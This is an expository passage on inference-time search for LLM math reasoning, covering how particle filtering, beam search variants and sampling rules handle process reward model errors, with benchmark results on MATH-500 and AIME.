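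If four prefixes score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, softmax sampling at temperature 1 picks them with probabilities of 33%, 30%, 20% and 17%. A beam of two would drop the last prefix, but four draws have a 51% chance of including it. When scores lie between 0 and 1, one prefix can be at most 2.72 times as likely as another at a single step. These ratios multiply across steps, so a consistent difference in scores can produce a ratio above 20,000 after ten steps.

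Puri and colleagues argue that the highest-scoring solution is especially sensitive to errors in the PRM, while a sample reflects the larger group of solutions that score reasonably well. Sampling limits how strongly the search acts on each score, but it cannot remove a consistent error.

Standard versions of the method use a different weight. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives it as the new score divided by the previous one:

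w = V(pₜ) / V(pₜ₋₁)

A prefix whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 gets a weight of 2, and one whose score stays at 0.9 gets a weight of 1. The second prefix's high score already raised its chance of selection in earlier draws, and dividing by the old score avoids counting it again. Multiplying the weights along a solution cancels the intermediate scores.

With eight equally good particles, each has a 34% chance of being left out of the random draws, and the search then loses it for good. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that overconfident PRMs can also give a few particles most of the weight, which makes the search nearly greedy. The paper's remedy, entropic particle filtering, adjusts the draws to preserve variety, and one version also looks ahead before weighting the particles.

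The table shows Puri and colleagues' results on MATH-500 with a budget of 64. DVTS runs beam search in several separate subtrees.

| Generator | Weighted best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

On AIME 2024, particle filtering solved one or two more problems than DVTS. Tran and colleagues later compared a standard particle method with beam search and best-of-N, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 32 particles. The particle method scored 86.7% on MATH-500, compared with 86.3% for beam search and 86.4% for best-of-N, but its average over four problem sets was slightly lower than both. The advantage of particle filtering may therefore depend on the generator or the choice of weights.

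Tran and colleagues also let a particle method draw from old prefixes. In the fairest comparison, where both versions used about 17,300 tokens per question, this raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 53.8%. They prove that, as N grows, the method samples in the proportions implied by the PRM's scores, so the proof doesn't protect against errors in those scores.

### Less weight on the scorer

In their study of how guided search scales, Yu and colleagues tried two simple changes to the step that keeps eight of 64 candidates. They measured how often the search kept at least one valid prefix, meaning one from which a rollout had reached the right answer.

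The first change was to draw the eight candidates at random, with probabilities based on exp(score/temperature). With DeepSeekMath, the search kept a valid prefix more often at every temperature tested. At a temperature of 10, the gain was 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH, and 11.2 on the hardest MATH problems with a scorer that had not trained on that level. Scores have almost no effect on the draw at this temperature. If they lie between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring candidate is at most 11% more likely to be drawn than the lowest.

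Choosing prefixes almost at random can win on this measure because only one of the eight chosen has to be valid. If six of the 64 candidates are valid, eight random picks include at least one of them 57% of the time, while the eight highest-scoring candidates may all follow the same mistaken idea. But the other random picks may be hopeless, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether complete searches solved more problems.

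The second change was to finish each candidate once and then score it with the same scorer. Using only this new score gave gains of 1.7 to 6.0 points, but averaging it equally with the old score lowered the MATH result by 0.8 points. Finishing 64 candidates at every step also takes a lot of compute.

### Matching the rule to the error

The methods address different kinds of error. In the table, "shared bias" means the scorer overrates several similar prefixes, and "late errors" are mistakes that lower the score only after further steps.

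| Method | Random noise | Shared bias | Late errors | Irreversible pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGB with an exact final check | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Width-limited tree search | partly | mainly through deletion | yes, while there is room | partly |
| Subpool selection | partly | a little | partly | yes |
| Maximin | partly | yes, if similar prefixes share errors | no | no |
| Particle filtering | partly | a little | no | no |

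A search method can return to a prefix without taking into account how its continuations scored. In subpool selection, a prefix keeps its original score even if all its continuations score badly. In the same case, width-limited search lowers the prefix's average, and VGB becomes more likely to leave the prefix. Maximin does neither, but it can keep an alternative in the beam until the late score is available.

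The studies mostly tested these rules separately, but some would combine easily. A width-limited tree search could use maximin to select which prefixes to keep, and Tran and colleagues showed that a particle method could draw from a pool that includes old prefixes.

All of these search rules still rely on a scorer or a vote to choose the final answer, except where a program can check it, so the generation-verification gap remains. In the tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 32 independent samples included a correct solution for 67.0% of questions on average, while the best search rule returned one for 54.7%.
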